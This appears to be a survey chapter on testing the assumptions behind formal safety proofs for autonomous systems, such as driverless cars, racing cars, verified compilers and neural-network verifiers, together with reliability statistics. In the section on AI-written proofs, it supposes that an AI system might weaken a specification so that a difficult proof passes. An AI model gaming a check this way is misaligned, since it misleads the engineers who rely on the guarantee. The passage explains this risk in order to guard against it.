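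With the reflective surfaces covered, the verified networks tested by Ivanov and colleagues completed 64 of 70 runs safely and the others 45 of 50, about 90% in both groups. These results show that the lidar equations were fairly accurate in those conditions. They do not show that verified networks are safer, although Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when there are no reflections. The experiment also used a lower standard of safety than the proof, because a run counted as safe unless the car hit a wall.

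The effort needed to verify the networks was more informative than the result. The tool had to divide the starting range into pieces of 0.2 cm to verify the two DDPG networks, while 0.5 cm was fine enough for the five TD3 networks. Ivanov and colleagues interpret a need for smaller pieces as a sign that a network may react strongly to small changes in its input. This suggests testing such networks first with faulty sensor data, although seven networks are too few to establish a rule.

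Ivanov and colleagues could also reproduce the crashes in simulation by removing five beams at random near the turn. The four networks they tested this way were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. On the real car in the uncovered corridors, the same networks had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of 10 runs. The fault was therefore easy to test for once it was known. Training a network to cope with it was harder, and neither algorithm they tried succeeded.

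### Simulators built on the same assumptions

A simulator can reveal a false assumption only if it represents something that the proof left out. Before removing any beams, Ivanov and colleagues trained the networks on the equations they used in the proof. A simulator built from those equations returns a correct distance for every beam, so no number of simulated runs would have exposed the fault.

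The simulator can also be one of the assumptions. Simulators, risk maps and similar fixed tools account for 10.0% of the tags in the survey by Li and colleagues. They point out that a guarantee can fail because such a tool differs from reality, even when the equations of motion are accurate.

Testers can check a simulated sensor by comparing its output with that of a real sensor in the same position. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) does this for the racing car, comparing an ideal scan of a right-hand turn with real scans from the same place. In the real scans, reflected beams appear as gaps in the walls. The paper treats these gaps as adversarial noise, meaning errors of the most harmful kind.

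Such a comparison is harder for a camera, because two images of the same scene differ in almost every pixel and most of the differences are harmless. Comparing the network's outputs makes more sense. In the braking example, testers could drive towards a parked lorry, reproduce the approach in the simulator, and compare the distances at which the network first detects the lorry. If it detects the real one at 42 m and the simulated one at 58 m, the simulator makes detection too easy, even if its images look realistic.

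Programs that reconstruct a scene from photographs can now produce very realistic images. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes these programs as promising but calls the soundness of their reconstructions an open question. A proof requires the simulator to produce every kind of image that could mislead the network, and realistic images do not guarantee that.

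### Carrying doubt about the model into the guarantee

Peper and colleagues propose a guarantee that weakens as the model becomes less certain. They start from a confusion matrix, like the one for the taxiing aircraft, but replace each probability with a confidence interval. If a network recognises an obstacle at 45 m in 180 of 200 images, the 95% interval for its detection rate is roughly 0.85 to 0.94. With 18 of 20 images, the interval is 0.68 to 0.99.

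1. Build a model from the intervals so that, with confidence 1 − α, it includes the real error rates.
2. Let a probabilistic model checker choose the worst error rates within the intervals. This gives a lower bound, 1 − β, on the probability that a run meets the specification.
3. Collect data in a new environment and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that the error rates there also lie within the intervals.

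For the original environment, the guarantee has one probability inside another:

Pr_data[ Pr_run(specification met) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α.

The inner probability covers chance during a run, and the outer one covers chance in the data used for the model. For a new environment, 1 − γ replaces 1 − α.

Peper and colleagues tried this on a simulated agent that has to reach a point whose position it can measure only with noise. In four data sets from an unchanged environment, 1 − γ was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments where the measurements had a constant bias, it was zero. This was an easy test, because even the mildest of the ten cut the agent's success rate from 100% to 50.5%. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller shifts, which they could not clearly classify as inside or outside the model, but a tester would most need help with those.

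Widening the intervals raises one part of the guarantee, 1 − γ, because they include more environments, but lowers the other, 1 − β, because the model checker can use more harmful error rates. The result also depends on how finely the model divides the agent's positions. In one comparison, halving the width of the tiles raised the lower bound on success from 0.036 to 0.9998. A safe system may therefore have a low bound because the tiles are too coarse.

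Peper and colleagues summarise an environment by the median of 1 − γ over all states, because states with little data had very low values. Up to half of the states can therefore have a lower value than the reported one. Testers would do better to keep the value for each state, which shows whether they need more images of that state.

The method treats the controller and the equations of motion as known, so it accounts for uncertainty only in perception. In the braking example, new images from a rainy day would lower 1 − γ if the network made more errors in the rain. Otherwise, 1 − γ would stay high, and the guarantee would still assume a deceleration of 8 m/s².

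### Watching the assumptions during operation

Tests before deployment cannot cover every road, so Fulton and colleagues recommend that a system keep checking its modelling assumptions while it operates. A single monitor for all of them would be hard to build. Ruchkin and colleagues use a separate monitor for each assumption, a method they call confidence composition. Each monitor estimates the probability that its assumption holds, and a formula combines the estimates into one figure for the whole guarantee. The simplest formula multiplies the estimates, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72.

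The tests used a simulated car that has to climb a hill and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. In each test, one monitor checked whether the system was in a state the proof covered, and the other checked whether recent measurements agreed with the equations of motion. In the table, the calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and the actual frequency of safe runs. The ranking score is the probability that a safe run receives a higher confidence than an unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

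| Monitor | Hill: calibration error | Hill: ranking score | Pipeline: calibration error | Pipeline: ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.796 |
| The other alone | 0.241 | 0.674 | 0.239 | 0.659 |
| Product of the two | 0.129 | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.821 |

The product was clearly better than either monitor on the hill, but on the pipeline it hardly improved on the better one. In the worst band of confidence values, it overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in both systems. With an error like this, a car that brakes only when the figure drops below a threshold may not brake when it should.

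Multiplying the rates at which two assumptions hold gives the exact rate at which both hold only if the assumptions are independent. Suppose rain on 10% of trips breaks both the braking assumption and the camera assumption, and nothing else breaks either. Both hold on 90% of trips, but multiplying gives 81%, a cautious underestimate. Now suppose rain breaks only the braking assumption and low sun breaks only the camera assumption, each on 40% of trips and never together. Both hold on 20% of trips, but multiplying gives 36%, an overestimate. Testers should therefore record which assumptions fail together, as well as how often each one fails.

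An accurate monitor can still raise an alarm too late. The car in the braking example can measure how well its brakes grip only by braking. At 17 m/s on the wet road it needs 28.9 m to stop, but the backup starts braking at 20 m, so an alarm based on the measured deceleration comes too late to prevent the crash. A rain sensor could give an earlier warning and make the car slow to 14 m/s. The guarantee would then depend on another assumption, that the sensor detects every surface on which the brakes are weak.

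### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

All these methods check assumptions that someone has already identified, and no one can list every condition a proof depends on. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a driverless vehicle in which three ordinary functions interfered with each other. A planner chose the path, a safety system braked hard when the vehicle strayed from the path towards an obstacle, and a steering controller limited the steering rate at low speed.

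When the vehicle had to turn sharply out of a junction opposite a concrete barrier, it could not steer quickly enough and headed for the barrier. The safety system braked, but the lower speed restricted the steering even more, and the vehicle could end up stuttering in the middle of the junction. An analysis traced the problem to the parameters that shaped the planned paths. The design had relied on the vehicle being able to follow these paths at low speed, but nobody had stated this assumption explicitly.

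One reply to the objection is to derive assumptions from data. Reachset-conformant models already do this for disturbances, and the intervals of Peper and colleagues do it for perception errors. The builders of the racing car could have logged scans in the real corridors, counted the missing beams in each scan and used the highest count as a bound in the proof. This works only for quantities that someone decides to record, and the data describe only the places where they were collected. Logs from corridors with covered surfaces, for example, would have given a bound that was much too low.

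Testers can also deliberately run tests in which each known assumption is false, as Ivanov and colleagues did when they removed beams. To find unknown assumptions, they need tests chosen without reference to the model, such as drives at random places and times. In every test, they should log whether each known assumption held, so that they can recognise failures that no known assumption explains, such as the three crashes that Goyal and colleagues traced to how the simulator recorded collisions. This search can reduce the number of unknown assumptions but can never show that none remain.

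The remaining option is to restrict the conditions in which the system operates, so that fewer assumptions can fail. Covering the reflective surfaces did this, as did narrowing the range of light levels and sun angles in the automated-landing study. Mitra and colleagues add that engineers should always keep at least one condition in which the system is known to work, so that the narrowing eventually stops.

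For the car, such a restriction might allow only dry roads, or limit the speed to 14 m/s on wet ones. Testers then no longer have to test the detector at 17 m/s in the rain, but they do have to test whether the car can detect that it has left the permitted conditions, for example when a dry road turns wet under a row of trees, and slow down before it reaches an obstacle there.

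## Assumptions about the specification and the proof tools

Testers usually judge whether a run has passed by the specification used in the proof. A road test can reveal that the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, because the car hits an obstacle, which the specification forbids. But if the specification itself is wrong, the proof can succeed and the tests can pass without revealing the mistake, because both rely on the same specification.

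### How a specification can be wrong

A specification can differ from what people intended. Suppose an engineer wants the car never to hit an obstacle, but writes "if the network reports an obstacle beyond the stopping distance, the car stops before reaching it". The car is travelling at 25 m/s, and the network misses a parked lorry completely. The backup starts braking 20 m from the lorry, and the car hits it at 17.5 m/s. Because the network reported nothing, the car has met the written requirement, and an automatic test marks the run as passed.

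A specification can also be incomplete. The requirement "The car never hits an obstacle" is correct, but a car that meets it may still stop on a railway crossing behind a queue of traffic. Tests of that requirement would pass however often the car did this.

Other requirements cannot be written at all. "Recognise a pedestrian" would have to be a condition on the values of the pixels, and engineers train a network because nobody knows such a condition. Verification tools for networks often prove a substitute called robustness. A network N is robust at an image x with radius ε if

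N(x′) has the same class as N(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Robustness means that no small change to the image alters the network's answer. This definition is precise, but it doesn't require the network to detect pedestrians, so a network that classifies every image as an empty road is robust everywhere.

Testers need evidence from outside the specification to find such errors. People can watch recordings of test runs and judge the outcome before they see the automatic verdict. Anyone watching would notice that the car had hit the lorry. Human judgement is the only standard available for recognising pedestrians, so two people can label the same images independently and then examine the ones they disagree on.

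Incident records are more useful for finding missing requirements. For each crash, complaint or near miss, an engineer asks which requirement the car violated. If it violated none and was still at fault, a requirement is missing. Before the car is on the road, records of human drivers can help, because people make some of the same mistakes, such as stopping on railway crossings.

A separate team can also write a second specification from the same informal description without seeing the first. A program then searches for runs that one specification accepts and the other rejects. Each such run reveals an error in one of the specifications or a question nobody had settled.

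A specification can still be incomplete. Paulson, in *Program verification is not all-or-nothing*, shows that even sorting a list has many requirements. The output must be in order and contain the same records as the input, and users may want equal records to keep their original order. A real program also has limits on time and memory. Paulson suggests proving the properties of the output and testing whether the program meets its real-time limits.

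### Bugs in verified distributed systems

A proof also depends on software and hardware that it does not cover, such as the proof tool, the compiler, the operating system and the processor. Together with the specification, these make up the trusted computing base, or trusted base, which is everything that the proof assumes and that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. The seL4 kernel is a well-known success of verification, but its project page, which Paulson quotes, lists assembly code, boot code and hardware among the assumptions.

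In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) investigated where three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, fail. In each system, several servers keep copies of the same data consistent. Each had a machine-checked proof and between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code. The team read the code and specifications, disturbed the network and file system while the servers ran, and checked for bugs known from other systems. They spent more than eight months searching for errors in the verified protocols, the rules the servers follow to coordinate.

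"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, and nine of those made servers crash or hang. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools. The components with bugs typically had only a few hundred lines of code.

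Most of these bugs came from a false assumption about the environment. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages, so an old message could arrive twice and overwrite newer data. Verdi erased its saved state before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Verdi also crashed in code generated from verified code, where a function ran out of memory when a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover memory use.

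One specification bug was a check in a Chapar example that did not test what it was meant to. It should have tested whether a photo existed once a post had announced it. Instead it tested the post again, which the program had just done, so the check could never fail. The other specification, IronFleet's, was incomplete because it did not require that a repeated request take effect only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that ensured this, and the proof still succeeded. IronFleet's developers already knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they defined the correctness property differently.

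This experiment suggests a general way to test a specification, which Fonseca and colleagues call negative testing. An engineer disables part of the software and repeats the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not require that part. In the braking example, an engineer could remove the code that releases the brakes once the obstacle has gone. The proof that the car never hits an obstacle would still succeed, which would show that the specification does not require the car to drive on.

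The method can be slow. Even after a developer had chosen the function to change, the tool needed an average of 18 attempts to find IronFleet's gap through one function and 8,015 through another. Fonseca and colleagues also recommend that people who did not write the specification write tests for it.

The tool bugs could have invalidated every proof. The IronFleet package contained 32-bit libraries for a 64-bit prover, so the prover crashed. The tool that managed the proofs stopped reading the output after a message that reported no errors, so it missed a later message about the crash. It then accepted any program, including one that asserted something false. The serious tool bugs were all outside the part that reasons about proofs. A simple precaution is to regularly test whether the tool rejects a false claim.

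Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed it with these bugs in mind, so we cannot infer from this result how many unknown bugs it would find.

For comparison, the team sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one protocol bug in every system. The team warns against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. But they found no protocol bugs in the verified systems in eight months, which is good evidence that the verified protocols are correct. The study provides no such evidence for the operating system or the core of the proof tools, because the team did not set out to search them.

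### Bugs in a verified compiler

A compiler translates a program into machine code, so if the compiler has an error, a property proved about the original program may not hold for the machine code. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each with only one correct result under the rules of the language. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. A compiler whose output differed from the majority was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers.

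One of the 11 was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof for most of its translation steps. Six bugs in its front end, which first processes the source program and was then partly unverified, caused it to silently produce wrong code. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on a 16-bit number. Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes. They found no errors in CompCert's optimisation stages in about six years of processor time, although they had designed Csmith to test those stages and had found bugs there in every other compiler.

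| Where the bugs were | Three distributed systems | CompCert, excluding crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Verified core | 0 | 0 |
| Specification or description of the processor | 2 | 2 |
| Unverified code around the core | 11 | 6 |
| Verification tools | 3 | None reported |

CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end. Bugs in code that a proof doesn't cover can therefore show where the proof is worth extending.

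The study is also relevant to whether a second specification helps. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, but they cite an earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program shared a substantial number of errors. Two teams that interpret the same vague sentence about safe driving may well make the same mistake, so agreement between their specifications is only weak evidence that they are correct.

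### What carries over to machines with learned components

Both studies concern conventional software, but a driverless car has similar interfaces. The code between the camera and the braking software can lose an image, deliver it twice or attach the wrong time to it, much as Chapar's servers mishandled messages. The racing car with the lidar reflections also failed where its proof relied on something outside the proof. It therefore makes sense to test these connections in a driverless car too, and to check regularly that the proof tool rejects false claims.

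These proportions do not apply to autonomous systems. Four systems are too few to estimate the share of failures that comes from interfaces, even for ordinary software. The faulty interface code in the distributed systems was also small enough to read and correct, whereas the part of a car outside the proof includes a network with perhaps millions of weights. An engineer cannot correct that network's failure to detect a pedestrian by changing one line of code.

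The good record of the verified cores does not fully carry over to autonomous systems, because a verified braking equation only describes a car, whereas a verified protocol is nearly the same thing as the program that runs on the servers.

Comparing several versions is also less reliable for networks than it was for the compilers. The compilers were designed separately, and the rules of the language determined the right answer. Networks trained on similar images may all miss the same unusual pedestrian, and a majority vote would then repeat the error.

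### Rounding errors in neural network verifiers

A robustness proof may not hold for the network that runs in the car. Computers usually store numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of digits, and round the result of each operation. In the 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Many verifiers analyse the network as if it used exact arithmetic. Some also make rounding errors in their own calculations.

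Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding errors can make the results of a verifier called MIPVerify wrong. They tested 64 images with five ways of computing each network, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of these, they found a slightly altered image that the network classified differently, although MIPVerify had reported that no such image existed. For one set of 32 photographs, the number of failures ranged from 6 to 25 depending on how the software did the calculation. They deliberately used images that the verifier only just accepted, so 82 in 320 is not an error rate for ordinary images.

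A verifier that handles its own rounding correctly can still be wrong about the deployed network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested eight verifiers on networks whose behaviour depended on the precision or order of the calculations. Every verifier missed this behaviour in at least two of the networks. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Szász and colleagues do not offer a sound verifier, and expect that one would need strong assumptions about the computer that runs the network.

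These networks were designed to deceive, but *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) also examines ordinary ones, using a certifier that has a correctness proof and calculates without rounding. The certifier accepts an image if the score of the chosen class exceeds every other score by more than Lε, where L limits how fast the difference between two scores can change. With L = 2 and ε = 0.3, the lead must be greater than 0.6.

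For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii up to about 0.000002, too small to matter in practice. A search at the usual radii found none among the certified test images. But when an attacker controlled the weights, the search at the usual radius refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates for a network that reads handwritten digits, and 7.9% of the certificates for one that classifies photographs. Murray's corrected check requires a larger lead, to allow for the largest possible rounding error anywhere within the radius.

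Rounding is therefore a small risk if a team trained its own network, but a serious risk if it downloaded the network from an untrusted source.

A competition provides evidence of how the tools perform on problems that were not designed to make them fail. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, gave seven tools the same tasks, awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for an incorrect one. They counted 62 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, 55 of them from one tool. When they accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by no more than a millionth, the count rose to 495. They added this tolerance because some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another.

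The organisers generally did not know the right answers in advance, so they could detect a false proof only if another tool produced a counterexample. Some false proofs may therefore have counted as correct. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had no recorded errors, but it uses β-CROWN, one of the methods that failed the tests of Szász and colleagues.

In the braking example, rounding adds the assumption that the network's outputs on the car's computer differ from those of the verified network by at most some amount δ. Testers can run the same recorded images through the network on the car's computer and through a high-precision copy, and log the largest difference. They have to repeat this whenever the processor or the software library changes. The test cannot prove that δ is large enough, but it would reveal a large loss of accuracy on the car's computer.

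### Proofs written by AI systems

The work required for proofs has limited all these methods, but it is now decreasing. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) judges that the leading AI systems of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof. The AI system proposes proof steps, and a conventional program checks them. If the checker is sound, a wrong proposal wastes time but cannot lead it to accept a false theorem.

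AI systems increasingly write the specifications too. In *AuXSpec* (2026), language models produce specifications, programs and proofs, and the core of the Lean proof assistant checks the proofs. *Specula* (2026) presents a fully automatic system in which AI agents write formal specifications of existing software, and argues that the technique can be reliable even though the agents are often unreliable.

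A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a theorem, but not that the theorem is what people wanted. An AI system that writes both the specification and the proof could make a difficult proof succeed by weakening the requirement, for example by adding "if the network reports an obstacle" to the rule that the car must never hit one. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* therefore urges special care in such cases and says that reviewing and testing specifications is more important than ever.

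Claude Code and ChatGPT helped develop the formal proofs for Murray's certifier, while Murray reviewed the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems. The experiments used a separate Python program as the certifier, and that program has no proof. A tester would therefore start with the theorem statements and the Python code.

In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026) had a language model review the specification for an online-banking example, draft proofs and write the program. The proofs apply only to the specification, and nothing proves that the program follows it. Adding scheduled and recurring transfers made the unverified program substantially longer but left the main invariant (a condition that must always hold) and its proof unchanged. Farchi also points out that an invariant may have held in every test only because no test exercised it.

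Specifications may not become easier to write as quickly as proofs do. *AI for software engineering* (2025) argues that writing formal requirements is as hard as writing programs, though in a different way, and suggests that AI could propose parts of them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists specification first among the obstacles to wider use of verification. It adds that verification still covers only a few critical components, such as operating-system kernels and compilers, while the software around them ships unverified.

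There are thus good reasons to expect human effort to move towards specifications and interfaces, but the evidence is mostly expert opinion and single case studies. Making proofs easier to produce could also reduce the number of unverified interfaces. Fonseca and colleagues estimated that verifying the communication code would have prevented about half of the shim-layer bugs. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on proofs about real system designs, predicts that agents will handle larger systems by proving a simple design first and then connecting it to more detailed versions.

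In the braking example, engineers could use less laborious proofs to cover the software that carries the network's reports to the brakes, including its behavior when a message is lost or arrives twice.

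## How much testing remains and how to share it out

Every part of a system that engineers prove leaves fewer situations to test, and they can calculate how many tests the rest need. Suppose the car in the braking example may fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which it has to stop for an obstacle. If the car fails on a share r of demands, independently each time, the probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most r when

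(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which requires n ≈ 3/r.

For r = 1/10,000, that is about 30,000 tests without a failure. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this kind of confidence means a series of passes this long would have had a probability of at most 5% if the true failure rate were above the limit. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the car is safe enough, because that probability also depends on what people had reason to believe before the tests.

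### What a proof saves

Suppose that a proof covers 95% of demands and the rest lie in the region of uncertainty, where the outcome depends on the network. If the car never fails outside the region, it can fail on up to 1 in 500 demands inside it and still meet an overall target of 1 in 10,000, because 0.05 × 0.002 = 1/10,000. Showing that the failure rate inside the region is no higher than 1 in 500 takes only about 1,500 tests.

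A random sample of 30,000 demands would include about 1,500 from the region. The proof removes the need for the other 28,500 or so, but the tests inside the region are still needed.

The result depends on the 5% figure being right. If the car moves to roads where 10% of demands fall in the region, the same 1,500 passes support a failure rate no lower than 2 in 10,000. Engineers can estimate the share from driving records, but if 50 of 1,000 recorded approaches were in the region, the true share could easily be 6%, which would require 1,800 tests.

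The tests must also have the same mix of speeds, obstacles and weather as real demands in the region. Falsification looks for the worst cases, so it finds failures sooner, but testers cannot count its runs towards the 1,500. If the car fails once in a representative series, the number of tests needed rises to about 2,400. In practice, engineers would probably retrain the network after a failure and then have to test the new one.

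### When the assumptions can fail

The figure of 1,500 also requires the proof's assumptions to hold on every demand outside the region. Let q be the share of demands in the region, p the failure rate there, and d the rate at which at least one assumption fails outside it. The overall failure rate is then at most

qp + (1 − q)d.

If engineers split the allowance of 1 in 10,000 equally between the two terms, p can be at most 1 in 1,000 and d at most 1 in 19,000. Showing the first limit with 95% confidence requires about 3,000 tests in the region, and showing the second with the same confidence requires about 57,000 observations in which every assumption held. The confidence that both limits hold is then at least 90%. Raising it to at least 95% requires 97.5% confidence in each limit.

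| Plan | Tests of the car's behaviour | Observations of the assumptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the whole system at random | 30,000 | None | 95% |
| Trust the proof completely outside the region | 1,500 | None | 95% |
| Split the allowance equally | 3,000 | 57,000 | At least 90% |
| Split it equally, with stricter claims | 3,700 | 70,000 | At least 95% |

The last plan requires more than twice as many runs as testing the whole system at random. One reason is that the formula counts every failed assumption as a crash, even though a car with weak brakes often stops in time. For a single version of the car, the method therefore saves effort only if checking an assumption takes less effort than testing the car's behaviour. In the last plan, an observation has to take less than about 37% of the effort of a full test.

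If an observation takes a hundredth of the effort of a test, it is best to give the region about 70% of the allowance. This requires about 2,650 tests and 115,000 observations, which together take 13% less effort than the equal split. With the best split, the method can save effort as long as an observation takes less than about half the effort of a test.

Each observation should check all the assumptions. If testers checked five assumptions in separate campaigns, each assumption would get a fifth of the allowance and need about 285,000 observations.

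Some observations are easy to collect but test very little. A fleet of cars can log thousands of ordinary stops a day, but braking gently at 2 m/s² does not show whether the brakes could have achieved 8 m/s². To check that assumption, testers need hard stops on the same mix of road surfaces the car will meet in use.

### Tests that resemble one another

All these numbers assume that the tests are independent. Suppose testers make their 1,500 approaches to 50 parked vehicles, 30 to each, and the network either always recognises a given vehicle or never does. The approaches then count as only 50 independent tests. Fifty passes support a failure rate of at most 5.8% in the region, which raises the overall limit from 1 in 10,000 to 29 in 10,000.

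In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let assessors include their doubts about independence in the calculation. They applied the method to the safety-protection system of a nuclear power plant and concluded that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. If test outcomes are dependent, software with an unacceptable failure rate can be very likely to pass a long series of tests.

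Faulty software can pass a series of tests without a failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives two possible explanations: the inputs may all have been easy, or the program that generates the tests may never produce the inputs on which the system fails. More tests of the same kind may not rule out these explanations, so assessors need other evidence. A few failures can help, presumably because they show that the tests can produce such inputs.

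Testers should use more parked vehicles and approach each one fewer times. They can also check whether the network's errors in earlier tests clustered by vehicle or weather. If they did, the number of vehicles or weather conditions is a better measure of the evidence than the number of images.

### Why two sensors do not square the failure rate

Even with a proof of the braking rules, the sensors still need statistical testing, which designers may hope to reduce by installing two sensors. If a camera and a radar each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000, multiplying the rates suggests that both will miss the same obstacle once in a million encounters. Testers could then run 3,000 tests on each sensor instead of 3 million on the pair.

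Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why this is wrong. Experiments have repeatedly shown that separately designed channels do not fail independently, because some demands are difficult for both. Let θ_A and θ_B be the probabilities that channels A and B fail on a particular kind of demand, and let p_A and p_B be their averages over all demands. The probability that both fail is

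p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where the covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be difficult for both channels.

For example, suppose heavy snow affects 1% of demands. In the snow, each sensor misses 10% of obstacles, independently of the other. At other times, neither misses any. Each sensor then misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 overall, but the probability that both miss the same one is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the 1 in 1,000,000 given by multiplying their overall miss rates.

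Testers who know about the snow can test in it separately and multiply the two sensors' miss rates there. But the sensors may share another difficulty that the testers don't know about. To avoid assuming that the sensors fail independently, testers have to run both on the same demands and count how often both miss. Supporting the true rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 demands. No number of tests will support a rate of 1 in a million, because the true rate is higher.

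### Combining belief in a proof with test results

Littlewood and Rushby also describe a case in which multiplication is correct. It came from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that this code was free of errors, so the channel was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The second channel is hard-wired and so simple that engineers might claim it has no design faults.

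Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. A channel is perfect if it will never fail, however long it operates. The system can then fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby cautiously assume that an imperfect channel fails whenever the other does, so

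probability of system failure ≤ p_A × p_B.

Difficult demands do not create the dependence here that they create between two fallible sensors, because the simple channel either has a fault on every demand or on none. If we know the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand and the probability that the simple channel has a fault, seeing the complex channel fail on a difficult demand does not change the second probability.

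In practice, assessors know neither probability exactly, and their doubts about the two channels may be connected. If the complex channel fails in a test, they may suspect that the designers misunderstood the requirements for both. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for causes that would make both channels fail, which gives an approximate limit of

C + P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are now the assessors' own estimates. They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, a limit that British assessors apply to common causes in civil nuclear systems. If P_A is 1/1,000 and P_B is 1/100, the result is 2 in 100,000. A better proof that cut P_B to 1/1,000 would only reduce this to 1.1 in 100,000, because doubts about common causes would remain.

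Engineers can estimate P_A from random tests. Littlewood and Rushby consider such tests feasible for failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000, provided the tests match real demands and the tester can reliably recognise a failure. The estimate P_B depends on the quality of the proof and on whether the specification is right. If the simple channel fails a single test, the claim that it is perfect is false, and engineers have to replace the channel.

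In the braking example, the camera with its network would be the complex channel and the backup the simple one. The formula applies only up to 17.9 m/s, so it does not replace any tests in the region of uncertainty. If the car also drives on wet roads, where the backup can be too weak even below that speed, P_B is 1 and the formula gives no better limit than for the network alone. Restricting the speed on wet roads could make the claim that the backup is perfect plausible again. Both channels would still use the same brakes, so the value of C for a car would have to include brake failures.

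### Starting from partial confidence

Zhao and colleagues combine prior belief with test results in a single calculation. Before the tests, assessors state only their confidence, θ, that the failure rate is no higher than the designers' target ε. This doesn't specify how the probability is distributed above and below the target, so Zhao and colleagues use the distribution that leads to the most cautious conclusion. They call this method conservative Bayesian inference.

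If no test fails, the most cautious distribution puts probability θ exactly at the target and the rest just above the required limit b. After n passes, the probability that the failure rate meets the limit is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues applied this to deaths caused by driverless cars. They set the limit at the 2013 US rate for human drivers, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the target at a hundredth of that. The table also shows the formula applied to the braking example, with a limit of 1 in 10,000 and a target of 1 in a million.

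| Confidence in the target before testing | Miles without a death | Braking tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Not used (ordinary calculation) | 275 million | 30,000 |
| 90% | 69 million | 7,500 |
| 10% | 476 million | 52,000 |

A good proof could therefore reduce the testing to a quarter. But if the prior confidence θ is 95%, the formula requires no tests, so the conclusion can rest entirely on belief. Zhao and colleagues want assessors to base θ on the proportion of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of safety faults. There is little such experience with learned components, so they suggest relying on simpler safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods.

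The method also limits what tests can show. If assessors state their confidence only in a target of 1 in a million, no number of passed tests will support a claim of 1 in 10 million.

Failures greatly increase the mileage this method requires. The ordinary calculation requires about 5 billion miles to support a claim that a car's death rate is 20% below that of human drivers, and about 43 deaths would be expected over that distance. After 43 deaths, the cautious method requires 79 billion miles, even if assessors began with 90% confidence that the car met the target. A car that almost never causes a death would meet the target, but 43 deaths would be nearly impossible for such a car. Under the most cautious distribution, the deaths are therefore strong evidence that the car missed its target.

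Assessors need a separate calculation for each kind of claim. Zhao and colleagues warn that a distribution that gives a cautious limit on the failure rate can be optimistic about another quantity, such as the expected number of failures. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst-case values for another quantity, the probability that software will run without failure in future.

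### A procedure for planning the tests

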